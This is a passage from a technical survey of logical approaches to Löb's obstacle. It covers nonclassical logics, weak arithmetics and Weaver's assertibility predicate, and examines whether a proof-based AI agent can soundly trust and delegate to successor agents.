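This doesn't restore delegation in general. The six-line derivation shows that a consistent system with "c or not c" can't also let the parent use the trust rule inside one of the two cases. The parent would have to give up reasoning by cases, which Caie lists among the possible responses to the liar paradox. But the parent's argument that a successor which acts will succeed uses trust inside a case, so the parent can't make that argument even though it has "c or not c" again.

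Maximising expected utility has a similar limitation. Caie shows that the usual calculation, which weights the value of each outcome by the agent's confidence in the corresponding state of the world, can still be used without excluded middle. But it assumes that the states form a partition, so that exactly one obtains, and he allows that a nonclassical logician might question that assumption. "The successor acts" and "the successor does not act" don't form a partition if there may be a gap. We could add "neither" as a third state, but then we'd need a score for it, and no setting of the registers corresponds to it. Williams likewise points out that the investor has no option between investing and refusing.

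Philosophers haven't settled on a rule. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, surveys three kinds of approach to moral decisions of this sort and thinks it is too early to tell which is right. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing accounts of when to choose an option whose permissibility is indeterminate, and proposes two others.

### Keeping "what is provable is true"

Pawlowski and Urbaniak start from the ordinary proofs that mathematicians write. It seems obvious that whatever can be proved this way is true. Their logics also have three values, but these stand for provable, refutable and undecidable.

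They argue that the Kleene tables don't suit this notion. If A is undecidable, so is "not A", and the table makes "A or not A" undecidable too, though any mathematician would call it provable. The same problem arises for sentences that aren't classical tautologies. Let A be the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and B the claim that it remains consistent when we add its Gödel sentence. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, decides neither. But B implies A, so "not B, or A" is provable.

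In their logic BAT, the values of the parts therefore don't always fix the value of the whole. If both parts are undecidable, "A or B" may be either undecidable or provable, and "A and B" either undecidable or refutable. For "it is provable that φ", which we can go on writing as □φ, the table is:

| φ | □φ |
|---|---|
| provable | provable |
| undecidable | undecidable or refutable |
| refutable | refutable |

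In BAT, □φ is provable only if φ is, so the trust rule is valid. In exchange, BAT gives up the guarantee of "A or not A" and allows "A or B" to be provable while "B or A" is undecidable.

Pawlowski and Urbaniak (2018), in *Many-Valued Logic of Informal Provability*, repaired this with a stronger logic, CABAT. It keeps only those ways of assigning values on which classically equivalent sentences have the same value and every classical tautology is provable. This restores excluded middle and every classical inference from finitely many premises, but not reasoning by cases with rules about the box. From A we may infer □A, and from "not A" we may infer □(not A). "A or not A" is provable. Yet if A is undecidable, "□A or □(not A)" may be refutable. So the parent again has both the split and the trust rule but can't combine them.

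CABAT doesn't guarantee □φ → φ either, because the conditional may be undecidable when both □φ and φ are. If we required □φ to be refutable whenever φ is undecidable, □φ → φ would always be provable. Löb's theorem would then fail, and full self-trust would be possible in an otherwise classical logic.

This works only if no sentence refers to its own provability, but a successor's design can introduce such a sentence. The following argument is not in the two logicians' papers. Suppose again that c amounts to □(c → G), where G is refutable. If c were provable, c → G would be refutable, and so would □(c → G), which is c. If c were refutable, c → G would be provable, and so would c. Hence c is undecidable, and so are c → G and □(c → G). This breaks the extra requirement. Self-trust for c → G is also undecidable, because together with the description of the successor it would refute c. The parent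 therefore lacks trust for exactly the kind of sentence on which a successor might wrongly act.

Pawlowski and Urbaniak want to add their provability predicate to arithmetic, where a parent could use it to describe a program. They sketch a staged construction like Kripke's, but report that the sentences a model leaves undecided keep the resulting logic from being classical. The conditions that turned BAT into CABAT would help, but they make the models hard to access. They leave the arithmetical theory for future work.

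## Proofs that cannot be reused or chained

The parent's argument has two steps. If the successor performs b, it has a proof of b → G, and if it has such a proof and performs b, the goal is achieved. To conclude that b achieves the goal, the parent has to chain these steps and use b in both. Logics without contraction restrict the reuse, and logics without cut restrict the chaining. Some weak systems of arithmetic keep classical logic and allow both, but they prove so little about large numbers that they can prove their own consistency.

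### Using a premise once

Zardini (2011), in *Truth Without Contra(di)ction*, keeps the truth schema for every sentence and gives up contraction, the rule that lets a proof use one premise more than once. A premise is then like a coin that can buy either tea or coffee. You can choose which one to have, but you need two coins to have both.

Murzi and Rossi (2018) show in *Non-contractability and Revenge* that we can use a theorem as often as we like, because we can repeat its proof. The limit on reuse applies only to suppositions, but the parent's argument consists largely of suppositions about what the successor might do.

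Without contraction, "or" splits into two notions, written ⊕ and ∨ here. Zardini's logic uses ⊕. Linear logic, the best-known logic without contraction, has both.

| | With ⊕ | With ∨ |
|---|---|---|
| "b or not b" | always provable | not always provable |
| A supposition used in both cases | counts twice | counts once |
| If G follows in each case, we get | G ⊕ G | G |

Let S be "the successor is built". The parent uses S twice, once to work out what happens if the successor acts and once to work out what happens if it doesn't. (The applications to the parent and successor in this section have no published source.) Only one of these cases will arise, so a disjunction of the two conclusions is enough, and if the case split used ∨, the parent would need S only once. But the case split available without further assumptions uses ⊕, and it gives the parent only "if S, then if S, then success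 or no change". The parent can avoid this problem by not supposing S. What a program would do if someone ran it is a fact about the program, and if the parent can prove this fact, it can use it twice.

The second use of b is harder to avoid. The two links give b → (b → G), which amounts to "not b ⊕ not b ⊕ G". If the successor doesn't act, nothing changes, so the parent can conclude "no change ⊕ no change ⊕ success". The parent would have to merge the two copies of "no change" to get "success or no change", and that merge is contraction again.

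In exchange, the agent is safer on its own than it was in LP. In LP, the same argument could yield c → G for the setting 1 and 7, and the rule then permitted c. Here the argument yields only c → (c → G), which permits nothing. Detachment is valid, so if the system proves b → G and the agent performs b, the goal follows. Proofs of b → G and b → ¬G don't refute b, because the refutation would use b twice. But if the agent performed b, the system could prove b and use it twice, and would then prove everything. So unless the system proves everything, the agent never acts on such a pair of proofs.

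### Making a premise reusable

Zardini's logic allows full classical reasoning about a sentence A if we add the rules that A gives "A and A" and that A ⊕ A gives A. There seems to be a case for adding these rules for actions. Zardini restricts contraction on the grounds that paradoxical sentences express unstable states of affairs, but a register that holds a 2 seems stable, since it still holds the 2 after we have drawn a conclusion from it.

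But Curry's paradox returns if c, the setting 1 and 7, is reusable and the successor performs c exactly if c → G is provable. Self-trust gives c → (c → G). Since c is reusable, c → G follows, so the successor has the proof it needs and performs c. By detachment, 1 × 7 = 12.

Marking some other sentence as reusable may have the same effect. If "the registers still hold 0" is reusable, the parent can merge the two copies of "no change". But if c is the only action this successor considers, the registers still hold 0 exactly when it doesn't perform c. "Not c ⊕ not c ⊕ G" then shrinks to "not c ⊕ G", which is c → G, and the paradox follows as before. Making S, "the successor is built", reusable is no safer. If the parent builds the successor exactly when it has proved that building it leads to success or no change, a reusable S lets the parent prove that building any successor, however reckless,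 leads to success or no change.

Adding "c ∨ not c" doesn't help either, because this stronger case split makes c reusable. Suppose we have c once. In the first case we get c again, so we have it twice. In the second case we have both c and "not c", from which everything follows, including "c and c". The premise "c or not c" also let the successor do the wrong thing in the partial logic K3.

The designer may not even have to mark anything. Let c again stand for □(c → G), and consider these steps:

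1. c → □c. Introspection, since c is □(c → G).
2. □c → □(c and c). Given a proof of c, write it out twice.
3. □(c and c) → (c and c). Self-trust.

Together they give c → (c and c), so c is reusable and the system proves everything. The three steps use transitivity but not contraction. A contraction-free system with necessitation and full self-trust therefore still proves everything if it can prove steps 1 and 2 about its own proofs. Both steps are facts about finite lists, and a parent that can't prove them understands the successor's program poorly.

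A designer might also want the system to work out which sentences it may reuse. Murzi and Rossi add an operator for "A is contractable", and call a sentence contractably true if it is both true and contractable. Let κ be the sentence "κ is not contractably true". They show that the system proves κ is not contractable. It follows that κ is not contractably true, which is κ itself, so κ is a theorem. But theorems are contractable, so the system contradicts itself. The proof uses a rule that a sentence is not contractable if assuming it contractable, any number of times, leads to absurdity. A referee objected that this rule merges repeated assumptions, which the logic is supposed to keep apart. Murzi and Rossi reply that without the rule they would need a separate notion of contractability for each number of uses, and could no longer blame contraction in general. The designer can avoid this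 dispute by keeping the list of reusable sentences outside the agent's language, but that doesn't stop the system from copying proofs.

Some positive results exist. According to Pakhomov's *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019), Beklemishev and Shamkanov found a contraction-free system in which an abstract version of Gödel's second theorem fails (*Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, 2016). The abstract version only assumes that the box meets certain conditions, so the system may not be able to describe and copy its own proofs. Zardini argued that the contraction-free theory of truth is consistent, but *A note on the cut-elimination proof in "Truth Without Contra(di)ction"* (2020) shows that the argument's treatment of sentences with "every" is inadequate. Contraction-free arithmetic also has difficulty with claims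 about all numbers, which matters for endless chains of successors.

### Proofs that cannot be joined

Ripley (2013), in *Paradoxes and failures of cut*, keeps contraction and every other classical inference, but not cut, the rule for chaining them. A ⊢ B means "B follows from A", and ⊢ B means "B is provable". Ripley reads these as limits on what one may assert and deny, so A ⊢ B means that one may not assert A while denying B. On this reading, cut means that if one may neither assert nor deny some sentence, one's other commitments must already be at fault. Ripley rejects this because one may neither assert nor deny the liar sentence, even when one's other commitments are not at fault.

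Ripley's system has a truth predicate that obeys the truth schema, yet the system does not prove everything. The agent needs only two of the properties that predicate provides, self-trust as a rule (whatever follows from A follows from □A) and necessitation. As before, let c stand for □(c → G).

1. c, c → G ⊢ G. Detachment.
2. c, □(c → G) ⊢ G. Self-trust.
3. c ⊢ G. The two premises in line 2 are the same sentence.
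4. ⊢ c → G. From line 3.
5. ⊢ c. Necessitation, since c is □(c → G).

Getting G requires joining lines 3 and 5, which we can't do without cut. The system therefore doesn't prove 1 × 7 = 12. But it proves line 4, which is all the proof-based action rule requires, so the agent may set the registers to 1 and 7.

The result is the same as in LP because Ripley's system and LP have the same theorems. Ripley's models use the values true, false and a middle value, as LP and K3 do. A sentence is provable in Ripley's system exactly if no model makes it plain false, which is also the test for being a theorem of LP with such a truth predicate. The two systems differ over what follows from premises, but the rule depends only on theorems, so giving up cut in this way permits exactly the same actions as using LP.

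Dittrich (2017), in *The inadequacy of nontransitive solutions to paradox*, objects that Ripley's system still both proves and refutes that the liar sentence is true. Zardini (2022), in *The Final Cut*, objects that some of the system's theorems are repugnant by themselves, even if nobody can combine them. Line 5, for example, proves that the successor will set the registers to 1 and 7. Ripley replies to the general worry by distinguishing strict from tolerant assertion. A proof of a sentence rules out strictly denying it, but may let us assert it only tolerantly, in a sense that also lets us deny it. That may be enough for discussing the liar, but there is no tolerant way to set a register.

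The agent does have an advantage over one that uses the merged arithmetic, where 2 × 6 ≠ 12 could be a theorem. Ripley shows that adding the truth predicate to this system yields no new theorems among the sentences that don't contain it, so we can keep the arithmetic of the registers classical. If the agent also has to check that b → ¬G is not a theorem, this veto blocks 1 and 7 and lets 2 and 6 through. But, as before, the search for a proof of b → ¬G may never end.

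Suppose now that the parent treats b as a separate sentence instead of defining it as □(b → G). It then has two separate links:

- b ⊢ □(b → G): the successor acts, so a proof exists.
- b, □(b → G) ⊢ G: a proof exists and the successor acts, so the goal is achieved.

Joining them requires a cut on □(b → G). Cobreros, Égré and colleagues say in *Reaching transparent truth* that chains of inference break only in paradoxical cases, which suggests that cut might be allowed everywhere else. Allowing it only for ordinary vocabulary is safe and lets the agent keep chaining its calculations about sums and products, but it doesn't cover the parent's cut, which is on a sentence that contains the box. If we write the box out in arithmetic, it becomes ordinary vocabulary, and Löb's theorem applies again.

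Barrio, Pailos and Szmuc point out in *A Recovery Operator for Nontransitive Approaches* that some cuts are safe even when they involve truth. Ripley gives a condition that would cover the parent's case. We may join the links if the first is valid by the stricter standard of K3, which here means that a proof plainly exists whenever the successor plainly acts. A well-designed successor might meet this condition. The parent can then derive b → G, but the successor can also derive it for every action, so the rule again permits everything.

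### Arithmetic without large products

In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) keeps classical logic but drops ordinary arithmetic's assumption that any two numbers have a product. A system can easily prove its own consistency if we add an axiom such as "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one," but adding such an axiom usually makes the system inconsistent. Willard constructed systems weak enough to include such an axiom and proved them consistent, assuming that the arithmetic they start from is true.

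An agent can still check its settings in these systems. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers, defined using division, and they prove every true calculation about given numbers, such as 2 × 6 = 12. They also prove a version of every Peano arithmetic theorem of the form "every number passes this check". They don't prove that x × y exists for all x and y.

*On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) explains the role of multiplication by comparing rates of growth. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has n + 2 binary digits. Squaring n times gives a number with more than 2ⁿ binary digits. If n is 300, the number produced by squaring has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

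Here is a simplified example of why this matters. Take the sentence "this sentence has no proof with a code below t". As with the similar sentence in LP, a system that trusts its own proofs of such checkable claims can prove it. But the proof has to mention t. If we reach t by doubling, describing it takes about one line per digit, so the proof's code is larger than t and there is no contradiction. If we reach t by squaring, a short description is enough, the proof's code falls below t, and the system has proved a falsehood. (The example has no published source.)

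What a system has to give up depends on the kind of proof it is to vouch for.

| Operations that the system proves always have a result | Proofs that it can show never lead to a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Addition, but not multiplication | Tableau proofs, which don't use detachment |
| Not even adding one | Ordinary proofs with detachment |
| Multiplication too | Herbrand proofs, which can be exponentially longer than tableau proofs |

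For the last kind, Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) gives axioms that can support a consistency proof for Herbrand proofs but not for tableau proofs.

Pakhomov found a more natural example of the second kind, without a specially constructed self-referential axiom. It is a set theory with an axiom for each individual finite number but no general principle that every number has a next one. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and those axioms are all true in some finite universe, so no proof leads to a contradiction. The theory can carry out a version of this argument about itself. Results of Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay show that it could not do so if it also proved that every number has a next one.

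### Why detachment matters so much

A tableau proof of B starts from "not B" and breaks sentences into their parts, branching where there are alternatives, until every branch contains a contradiction. The tableau method has no rule of detachment. Leaving the rule out doesn't change which sentences we can prove, but it can make proofs much longer.

Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that merely letting tableau proofs use "A or not A" as an axiom restores detachment. Suppose we already have proofs of A and of A → B. To prove B, we start from "not B" and branch into A and "not A". The proof of A → B closes the first branch, and the proof of A closes the second. The new proof is about as long as the two old ones together, just as with detachment. Although "A or not A" was already a theorem of Willard's system, allowing it as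 an axiom for every sentence makes the system inconsistent.

Without the axiom, B still has a tableau proof, but it may be so long that a weak system can't prove that the number coding it exists. So the system may prove that no tableau proof ends in a contradiction but be unable to rule out a contradiction reached by detachment. For the same reason, a parent that trusts the successor's tableau proofs of A and of A → B has no general assurance about B. The successor must find a new tableau proof of B before it may act on B.

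This would make building on earlier results very inefficient, but Willard found a partial remedy. In a system where addition always has a result, the successor may reuse earlier theorems of the form "every number passes this check" or "some number passes this check". If the successor may also reuse theorems of the form "for every number there is another that passes this check", the system can no longer prove its own consistency without being inconsistent.

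Avoiding cut doesn't by itself get around Löb's theorem. Visser (2022), in *Friedman-reflexivity*, studies statements that play the role of "A is consistent" and defines each as the weakest assumption that lets a base theory reconstruct A. Over a suitable weak base, these statements express consistency for cut-free and similarly restricted proofs. If we define "provable" from them in the usual way, as "the negation is not consistent", this notion of provability always meets the provability conditions. It also obeys Löb's theorem whenever one of the two theories can handle finite sequences of arbitrary objects.

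Visser gives a case in which self-trust holds, the theory of the order of the natural numbers. But that theory settles every question in its language, and "B is provable" is equivalent to B. Visser asks whether there is a more inspiring example. A parent could hardly use this one, because the order of the numbers is not enough to describe a successor's program.

### From consistency to trust

Even a proof of consistency is weaker than line 2 of the parent's argument, that what the successor proves is true, because a consistent system can prove falsehoods. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic". Similarly, a consistent system might prove that the successor will set the registers at some time, although it never does. Such a proof would be useless for the plant that overheats at noon.

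Consistency is more useful for claims about all times. Suppose a system proves that the plant never overheats, but the plant overheats at some hour. A calculation would show this, and the system would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, the claim is true. We can see this from outside, but the parent has to prove it inside the system, which requires proving that the calculation, written out as a proof, exists as a number. A weak system may be unable to do this. Willard shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove self-trust for all claims of the form "every number passes this check", even if it doesn't prove that every number has a next one.

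Willard does obtain self-trust for simpler sentences. One extended system proves about itself that if there is a proof of a finite calculation, or of a claim that some number passes a check, then that sentence is true. The proofs may be tableau proofs that reuse earlier theorems of these two forms.

This is enough for the registers. Suppose the successor may set them to x and y only after proving in this way that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. For each of the 81 settings, the parent can prove that if the successor has such a proof, the setting is correct. It can prove, for example, that the successor won't choose 1 and 7, which it couldn't do in Peano arithmetic. So the parent can approve a successor that reasons in the parent's own system, which uses classical logic. With numbers this small, the successor could instead calculate the sum and product before setting the registers, and the parent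 would need no self-trust. Self-trust helps more when checking the claim would take a calculation too long to carry out.

However, the designer must require the successor to prove that the setting is correct, not just b → G with b spelled out as "a proof of b → G exists". Then b → G means that either no number codes such a proof or the goal is achieved. That is a claim about all numbers, so the self-trust doesn't cover it. If it did, the system would prove c → G for 1 and 7 as well.

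For claims about all numbers, Willard's system proves a weaker kind of trust. If "every number passes this check" has a proof, then for every number x, all numbers below the square root of x pass. The system can't get from this to full trust, even though every number is below the square root of some larger number, because it can't prove that every number has a square.

It can still prove this for any particular number it can write down. So if the successor has proved that the plant never overheats, the parent can conclude that the plant won't overheat during the first thousand hours, or before any other deadline the parent can name.

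## Acting on what is assertible instead of what is true

Most of the attempts so far have tried to let the parent infer that a claim is true from the successor's proof of it. Weaver proposes that the parent conclude only that the claim is *assertible*, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification, and that the designer let the parent act on assertible claims as if they were true. In this section □φ means "φ is assertible". We write Prov φ for "φ is provable in the agent's own system", which the box meant until now.

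### Four puzzles

The proposal starts from four situations in which an agent seems to know enough to act, but the proof-based action rule forbids the action. Weaver adapted most of them from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

- *Trusting an assistant.* As we saw, an assistant's report that it has proved A gives the agent Prov A but not A.
- *Trusting oneself.* The agent has a short argument that A is provable, and even a procedure that would produce the proof, but the proof itself is astronomically long.
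- *From each case to all cases.* The agent proves that A(n) is provable for every number n, but it can't prove "for every n, A(n)".
- *A, or A is provable.* The agent proves this without proving either half. In the MIRI interview, Weaver's example is a spaceship that won't blow up if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that *provably* won't blow up if the hypothesis is false. Nobody had proved the hypothesis at the time, so the builder couldn't tell which half to rely on.

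Letting the agent act on Prov A as well settles the first two puzzles but, as we saw, not the fourth. It doesn't settle the third either, because no consistent system that contains arithmetic can always get from "every A(n) is provable" to "for every n, A(n)". For example, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite check shows this. If n does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So the system can prove that every A(n) is provable. If it could then prove "for every n, A(n)", it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

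A cruder idea is to ignore the word "provable" when deciding what a sentence permits. Weaver shows that this turns some truths into falsehoods. Peano arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable in it, then 0 = 1 is provable in it. Without "provable", this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

### The axioms

Weaver adds a predicate for "is assertible" to the language of arithmetic. It applies to code numbers of sentences, including sentences that contain the predicate itself. It has these axioms:

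| Form of sentence | Axiom |
|---|---|
| A and B | □(A and B) ↔ (□A and □B) |
| A or B | □(A or B) ↔ (□A or □B) |
| for every n, A(n) | □(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, □A(n) |
| for some n, A(n) | if □A(n) for some n, then □(for some n, A(n)) |
| if A then B | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) |
| any sentence A | A → □A |

The last axiom is called *capture*. The logic is intuitionistic, but sentences of ordinary arithmetic still obey excluded middle.

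Weaver's *The semantic conception of proof* (2011) explains what is supposed to make these axioms true. A proof in this sense is a piece of language that compels rational acceptance, whatever system it belongs to. It has to be recognisable as a proof, so a proof of A also shows that A has a proof, which is the argument for capture. The axiom for "every" requires turning separate proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on into one proof, so Weaver allows proofs to be infinitely long.

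For any arithmetical sentence, the agent can use excluded middle and capture to prove that either the sentence or its negation is assertible, even if no program will ever settle which. (This consequence is worked out here.) An agent that acts on □A may therefore be relying on a justification that no machine could store, which is a large concession for a theory of machines.

Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, also connects capture with the philosopher Michael Dummett's principle that any true statement can in principle be known to be true. According to *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023), this axiom also appears in intuitionistic logics of knowledge.

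Weaver deliberately leaves out the converse of capture, □A → A, which is called *release*. Assuming release would be circular, even though it seems obvious that whatever has a perfect justification is true. An argument that used release would count as perfectly justified on the strength of release itself. Weaver compares this with consistency. Someone who accepts a system should be willing to add an axiom that this system is consistent, but not an axiom that the *enlarged* system, including that very axiom, is consistent, because any such axiom produces an inconsistency. Weaver refuses release even for 0 = 1. A rationally compelling proof that 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but "outrageous" does not mean "false", and there is no external guarantee that the axioms we go on accepting will stay consistent.

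### "This sentence is not assertible"

Let L be equivalent to ¬□L. With "true" in place of "assertible", L would be the liar sentence. Weaver derives the first three of these lines, and the fourth follows from them:

1. ¬L. Suppose L. Then ¬□L, because that is what L says, and □L by capture.
2. □¬L. Capture.
3. □L → □(0 = 1). If L and ¬L are both assertible, so is a contradiction.
4. ¬¬□(0 = 1). Suppose ¬□(0 = 1). Then ¬□L by line 3, which is L, and this contradicts line 1.

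Release would turn this into a contradiction. From □L → L and line 1 we get ¬□L, which is L, so we would have both L and ¬L.

Excluded middle also causes a problem, because it would make 0 = 1 assertible. Either □L or ¬□L would have to hold. If □L, then □(0 = 1) by line 3. If ¬□L, then L, which contradicts line 1, so everything follows, including □(0 = 1). Having □(0 = 1) isn't yet a contradiction, but it would be disastrous for an agent that may act on assertible claims.

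In classical logic, line 4 would mean that 0 = 1 is assertible. In intuitionistic logic, it means only that assuming ¬□(0 = 1) leads to a contradiction. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) interprets it as meaning that we can't rule out that a falsehood is assertible. Weaver had already concluded in *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009) that anyone who proved that we reason consistently could turn that proof into a proof of a falsehood, so our only hope of being consistent is to avoid principles that would let us prove that we are consistent.

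A stronger form of Löb's theorem applies here. Visser and Litak (2024) show in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* that capture and self-referential sentences together yield (□φ → φ) → φ for every φ. Weaver's system has what their proof needs, though the application to his agents is made here, not in their paper. Let φ be "1 × 7 = 12". Since Weaver's agent can refute φ, it can also refute □φ → φ, the instance of release stating that it can be trusted about φ. A classical agent merely fails to prove that instance.

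### A system that finds all its theorems assertible

Weaver builds the agent's system by adding the axioms for the box to a base system that contains Peano arithmetic. One more axiom, the *jump axiom*, states that all the other axioms are assertible.

The system can then vouch for itself, in the following sense. The jump axiom covers every axiom except itself, and capture covers the jump axiom. Now take any proof and go through it line by line. Each line is either an axiom, and so assertible, or follows by detachment from earlier lines. If those earlier lines, A and A → B, are assertible, then B is assertible by the axiom for "if". So every line is assertible, including the last. This is an ordinary induction on the length of the proof, which the system can carry out, so it proves

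for every sentence φ: Prov φ → □φ.

Weaver calls this *assertible soundness*. It is a weaker form of self-trust, which the agent has in place of Prov φ → φ.

The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can prove for every n that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, as in the third puzzle. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible by assertible soundness, and the claim that no number codes such a proof is assertible by the axiom for "every". This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because without release the agent can't infer "I am consistent" from "my consistency is assertible".

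Elsewhere Weaver allows release as a rule of inference, which lets you infer A once you have *proved* □A. The 2013 system omits this rule to keep assertible soundness simple. Weaver notes that if a proof used the rule k times, its conclusion would only be assertible with k + 1 boxes in front of it.

### The box rule

What the logic doesn't release, the designer releases in the agent's behaviour. The *box rule* is that whenever A licenses an action, □A licenses it too. By applying the rule again, the agent may also act on □□A, and so on. This settles all four puzzles:

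- In the first two, the agent knows Prov A, which gives □A.
- In the third, it knows Prov A(n) for every n, so it has □A(n) for every n, and hence □(for every n, A(n)).
- In the fourth, A gives □A by capture and Prov A gives □A by assertible soundness, so the agent has □A either way.

The box rule avoids the mistake of ignoring the word "provable". The agent can't derive □(A → B) from Prov A → Prov B, because the axioms let it take an implication out of a box but not put one in.

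For the two registers, the rule permits an action b after a proof of b → G or of □(b → G), with any fixed number of boxes in front. In the second case, given b and □(b → G), capture yields □b, and the axiom for "if" then yields □G. Without release, the agent cannot infer G from □G, so whether G actually comes about has to be judged from outside the system.

### What protects the agent

Weaver answers that question with a second theorem. If the base system is sound, meaning that its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, then no false sentence of arithmetic is a theorem of the enlarged system, either by itself or with any finite number of boxes in front of it.

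The proof rejects sentences in stages. At stage 0 we reject every false sentence of arithmetic, but no sentence of the form □A. At each later stage we reject □A if we rejected A at the stage before. We reject "if A then B" at a stage if, at that stage or an earlier one, we reject B but not A. "And", "or", "every" and "some" work as usual. We never reject capture, A → □A, because we always reject A before □A. We do reject release, □A → A, when A is a false sentence of arithmetic, because at stage 0 we reject A but not □A. Weaver reports that we never reject an axiom, and that detachment never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one. So we never reject a theorem. We reject 1 × 7 = 12 at stage 0, □(1 × 7 = 12) at stage 1, □□(1 × 7 = 12) at stage 2, and so on, so none of these is a theorem.

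This is a better guarantee than LP gave. (The argument in this paragraph and the next has no published source.) Suppose the agent performed c, the setting 1 and 7, because it had a proof of c → G with some number of boxes in front. Then c would be true and G false, so c → G would be false. We can write c → G in arithmetic even if c is a claim about the agent's own proofs, since Prov, unlike □, is an arithmetical notion. By the theorem, the agent can't have had such a proof. In LP, describing c as a claim about the agent's own proofs let the rule permit every action.

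Conflicting proofs are harmless for the same reason. If the agent performs b, then one of b → G and b → ¬G is false, so the agent can't have proved both, with or without boxes. But the agent can't always reason this way itself. From b, □(b → G) and □(b → ¬G) it derives □(0 = 1). It can't then refute b, because it has no proof that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

If the base system is consistent, the enlarged system never proves ¬□A for any A. Weaver points out that we can take any model of the base system and count every sentence as assertible. The axioms for the box and the jump axiom all hold in this model. Assertible soundness holds in it too, trivially, because everything is assertible. So the parent learns very little about φ from a proof of Prov φ → □φ alone. It can't use the proof to show that the successor will never prove 1 × 7 = 12, but it can show that this statement about the successor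 is assertible, and the box rule lets it act on that.

### A consistent base that isn't sound

The theorem assumes that the base system is sound, and consistency would not be enough. Weaver shows this with the base that consists of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This base is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But the agent that uses it can reason as follows, where the last line goes one step beyond Weaver's example:

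1. Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1. This is the false axiom.
2. Prov(0 = 1), because the agent's system contains Peano arithmetic.
3. □(0 = 1). Assertible soundness.
4. □(c → G), for any action c and any goal G, because 0 = 1 implies everything.

The box rule now permits every action. The agent may set the registers to 1 and 7 and lose 1000, even though its system is consistent and proves that 1 × 7 is not 12.

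The agent would have been safe with the same axioms and no box rule. If it performed c, its system would prove c, as we saw earlier, and c → G would then give 1 × 7 = 12, which the system doesn't prove because it is consistent. The original rule therefore needs only consistency to avoid 1 and 7, while the box rule needs the axioms to be true, at least in what they imply about proofs.

The agent can't tell from its own proofs whether its base system is true. Assertible soundness and assertible consistency are theorems with or without the false axiom, so an agent that is about to lose 1000 can prove both, just as a safe agent can. The evidence has to come from someone who understands the base system and has grounds to think it true. Few people would dispute that Peano arithmetic is true, but judging stronger systems to be true takes stronger assumptions. Weaver expects a similar theorem for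 standard set theory, but only on the assumption that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove there are any.

### Delegating with nine boxes

The box rule lets an agent rely on a proof that somebody has already found, but delegation also involves proofs that the successor has yet to find. Weaver handles these by counting boxes, and explained the idea to MIRI with small numbers. Let □⁹G stand for G with nine boxes in front. The parent may take an action once it has proved that the action leads to □⁹G, and it builds a successor that must meet the stricter standard □⁸G. As in the original argument, we assume the parent can prove that the successor will take some action.

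1. If the parent builds the successor, the successor performs some action b, and Prov(b → □⁸G). The parent sees this from the successor's design.
2. □(b → □⁸G). Assertible soundness.
3. □b. Capture.
4. □⁹G. The axiom for "if".

The parent has therefore proved that building the successor leads to □⁹G, as its own rule requires. Line 2 replaces self-trust, and detachment now happens inside the box. The successor can approve its own successor, which must prove □⁷G, and so on down to an agent that must prove G itself.

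The safety of such a chain follows from Weaver's second theorem, though nobody seems to have written down the argument. Suppose some agent in the chain performs c after proving c → □⁸G, and the goal G fails. Since c is true, we can add it to the base system as an axiom and the system stays sound. The enlarged system then proves □⁸G although G is false, which contradicts the theorem. The argument works for any fixed number of boxes, and for building an agent as well as for setting a register. It assumes that the axioms describing the machines are true. A designer who wants a million successors can start with a million boxes without making the chain less reliable.

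This arrangement makes it harder for an agent to rely on an assistant. Suppose the agent with eight boxes asks an assistant for help, and the assistant reports a proof of b → □⁸G. The agent can conclude only b → □⁹G, which has one box too many. It has to fetch the proof and check it, so the first puzzle returns. Weaver concedes that the standards in the chain "do not respect the box rule" and suggests that transfinite numbers of boxes might fix this, but doesn't pursue the idea. In a finite chain, an agent can use each box either to build a successor or to accept an assistant's report.

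The parent and successor can't usefully share one standard. Let X be the condition on the goal that both accept. The four lines above give the parent □X, but it needs X, so it has to prove □X → X. Once it does, X is a theorem by the principle of Visser and Litak, (□X → X) → X. Every action then provably leads to X, so the rule permits them all. This is Löb's obstacle again, with "assertible" in place of "provable". The standard therefore has to become stricter with each successor, and an ordinary number of boxes eventually runs out.

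### Boxes without end

Weaver gets an endless chain by using a number of boxes that can be lowered by one forever. To do this, Weaver adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the system, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all of these axioms, because they can't go down by one forever. But any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them, so adding them doesn't make the base inconsistent.

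The first agent must prove that its action leads to G with κ₁ boxes in front, its successor needs κ₂ boxes, and so on. The parent approves the successor by the same four lines as before. All the agents reason in one system. The later agents seem to have stricter standards, but Weaver argues that the standards are effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values. One can think of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. Weaver calls the formal system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem as currently posed has a standard solution.

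Weaver doesn't prove the two theorems again for the system with the new constants, but assumes that versions of both hold. They can't both hold. The following derivation has no published source, but it uses only the axioms and assertible soundness:

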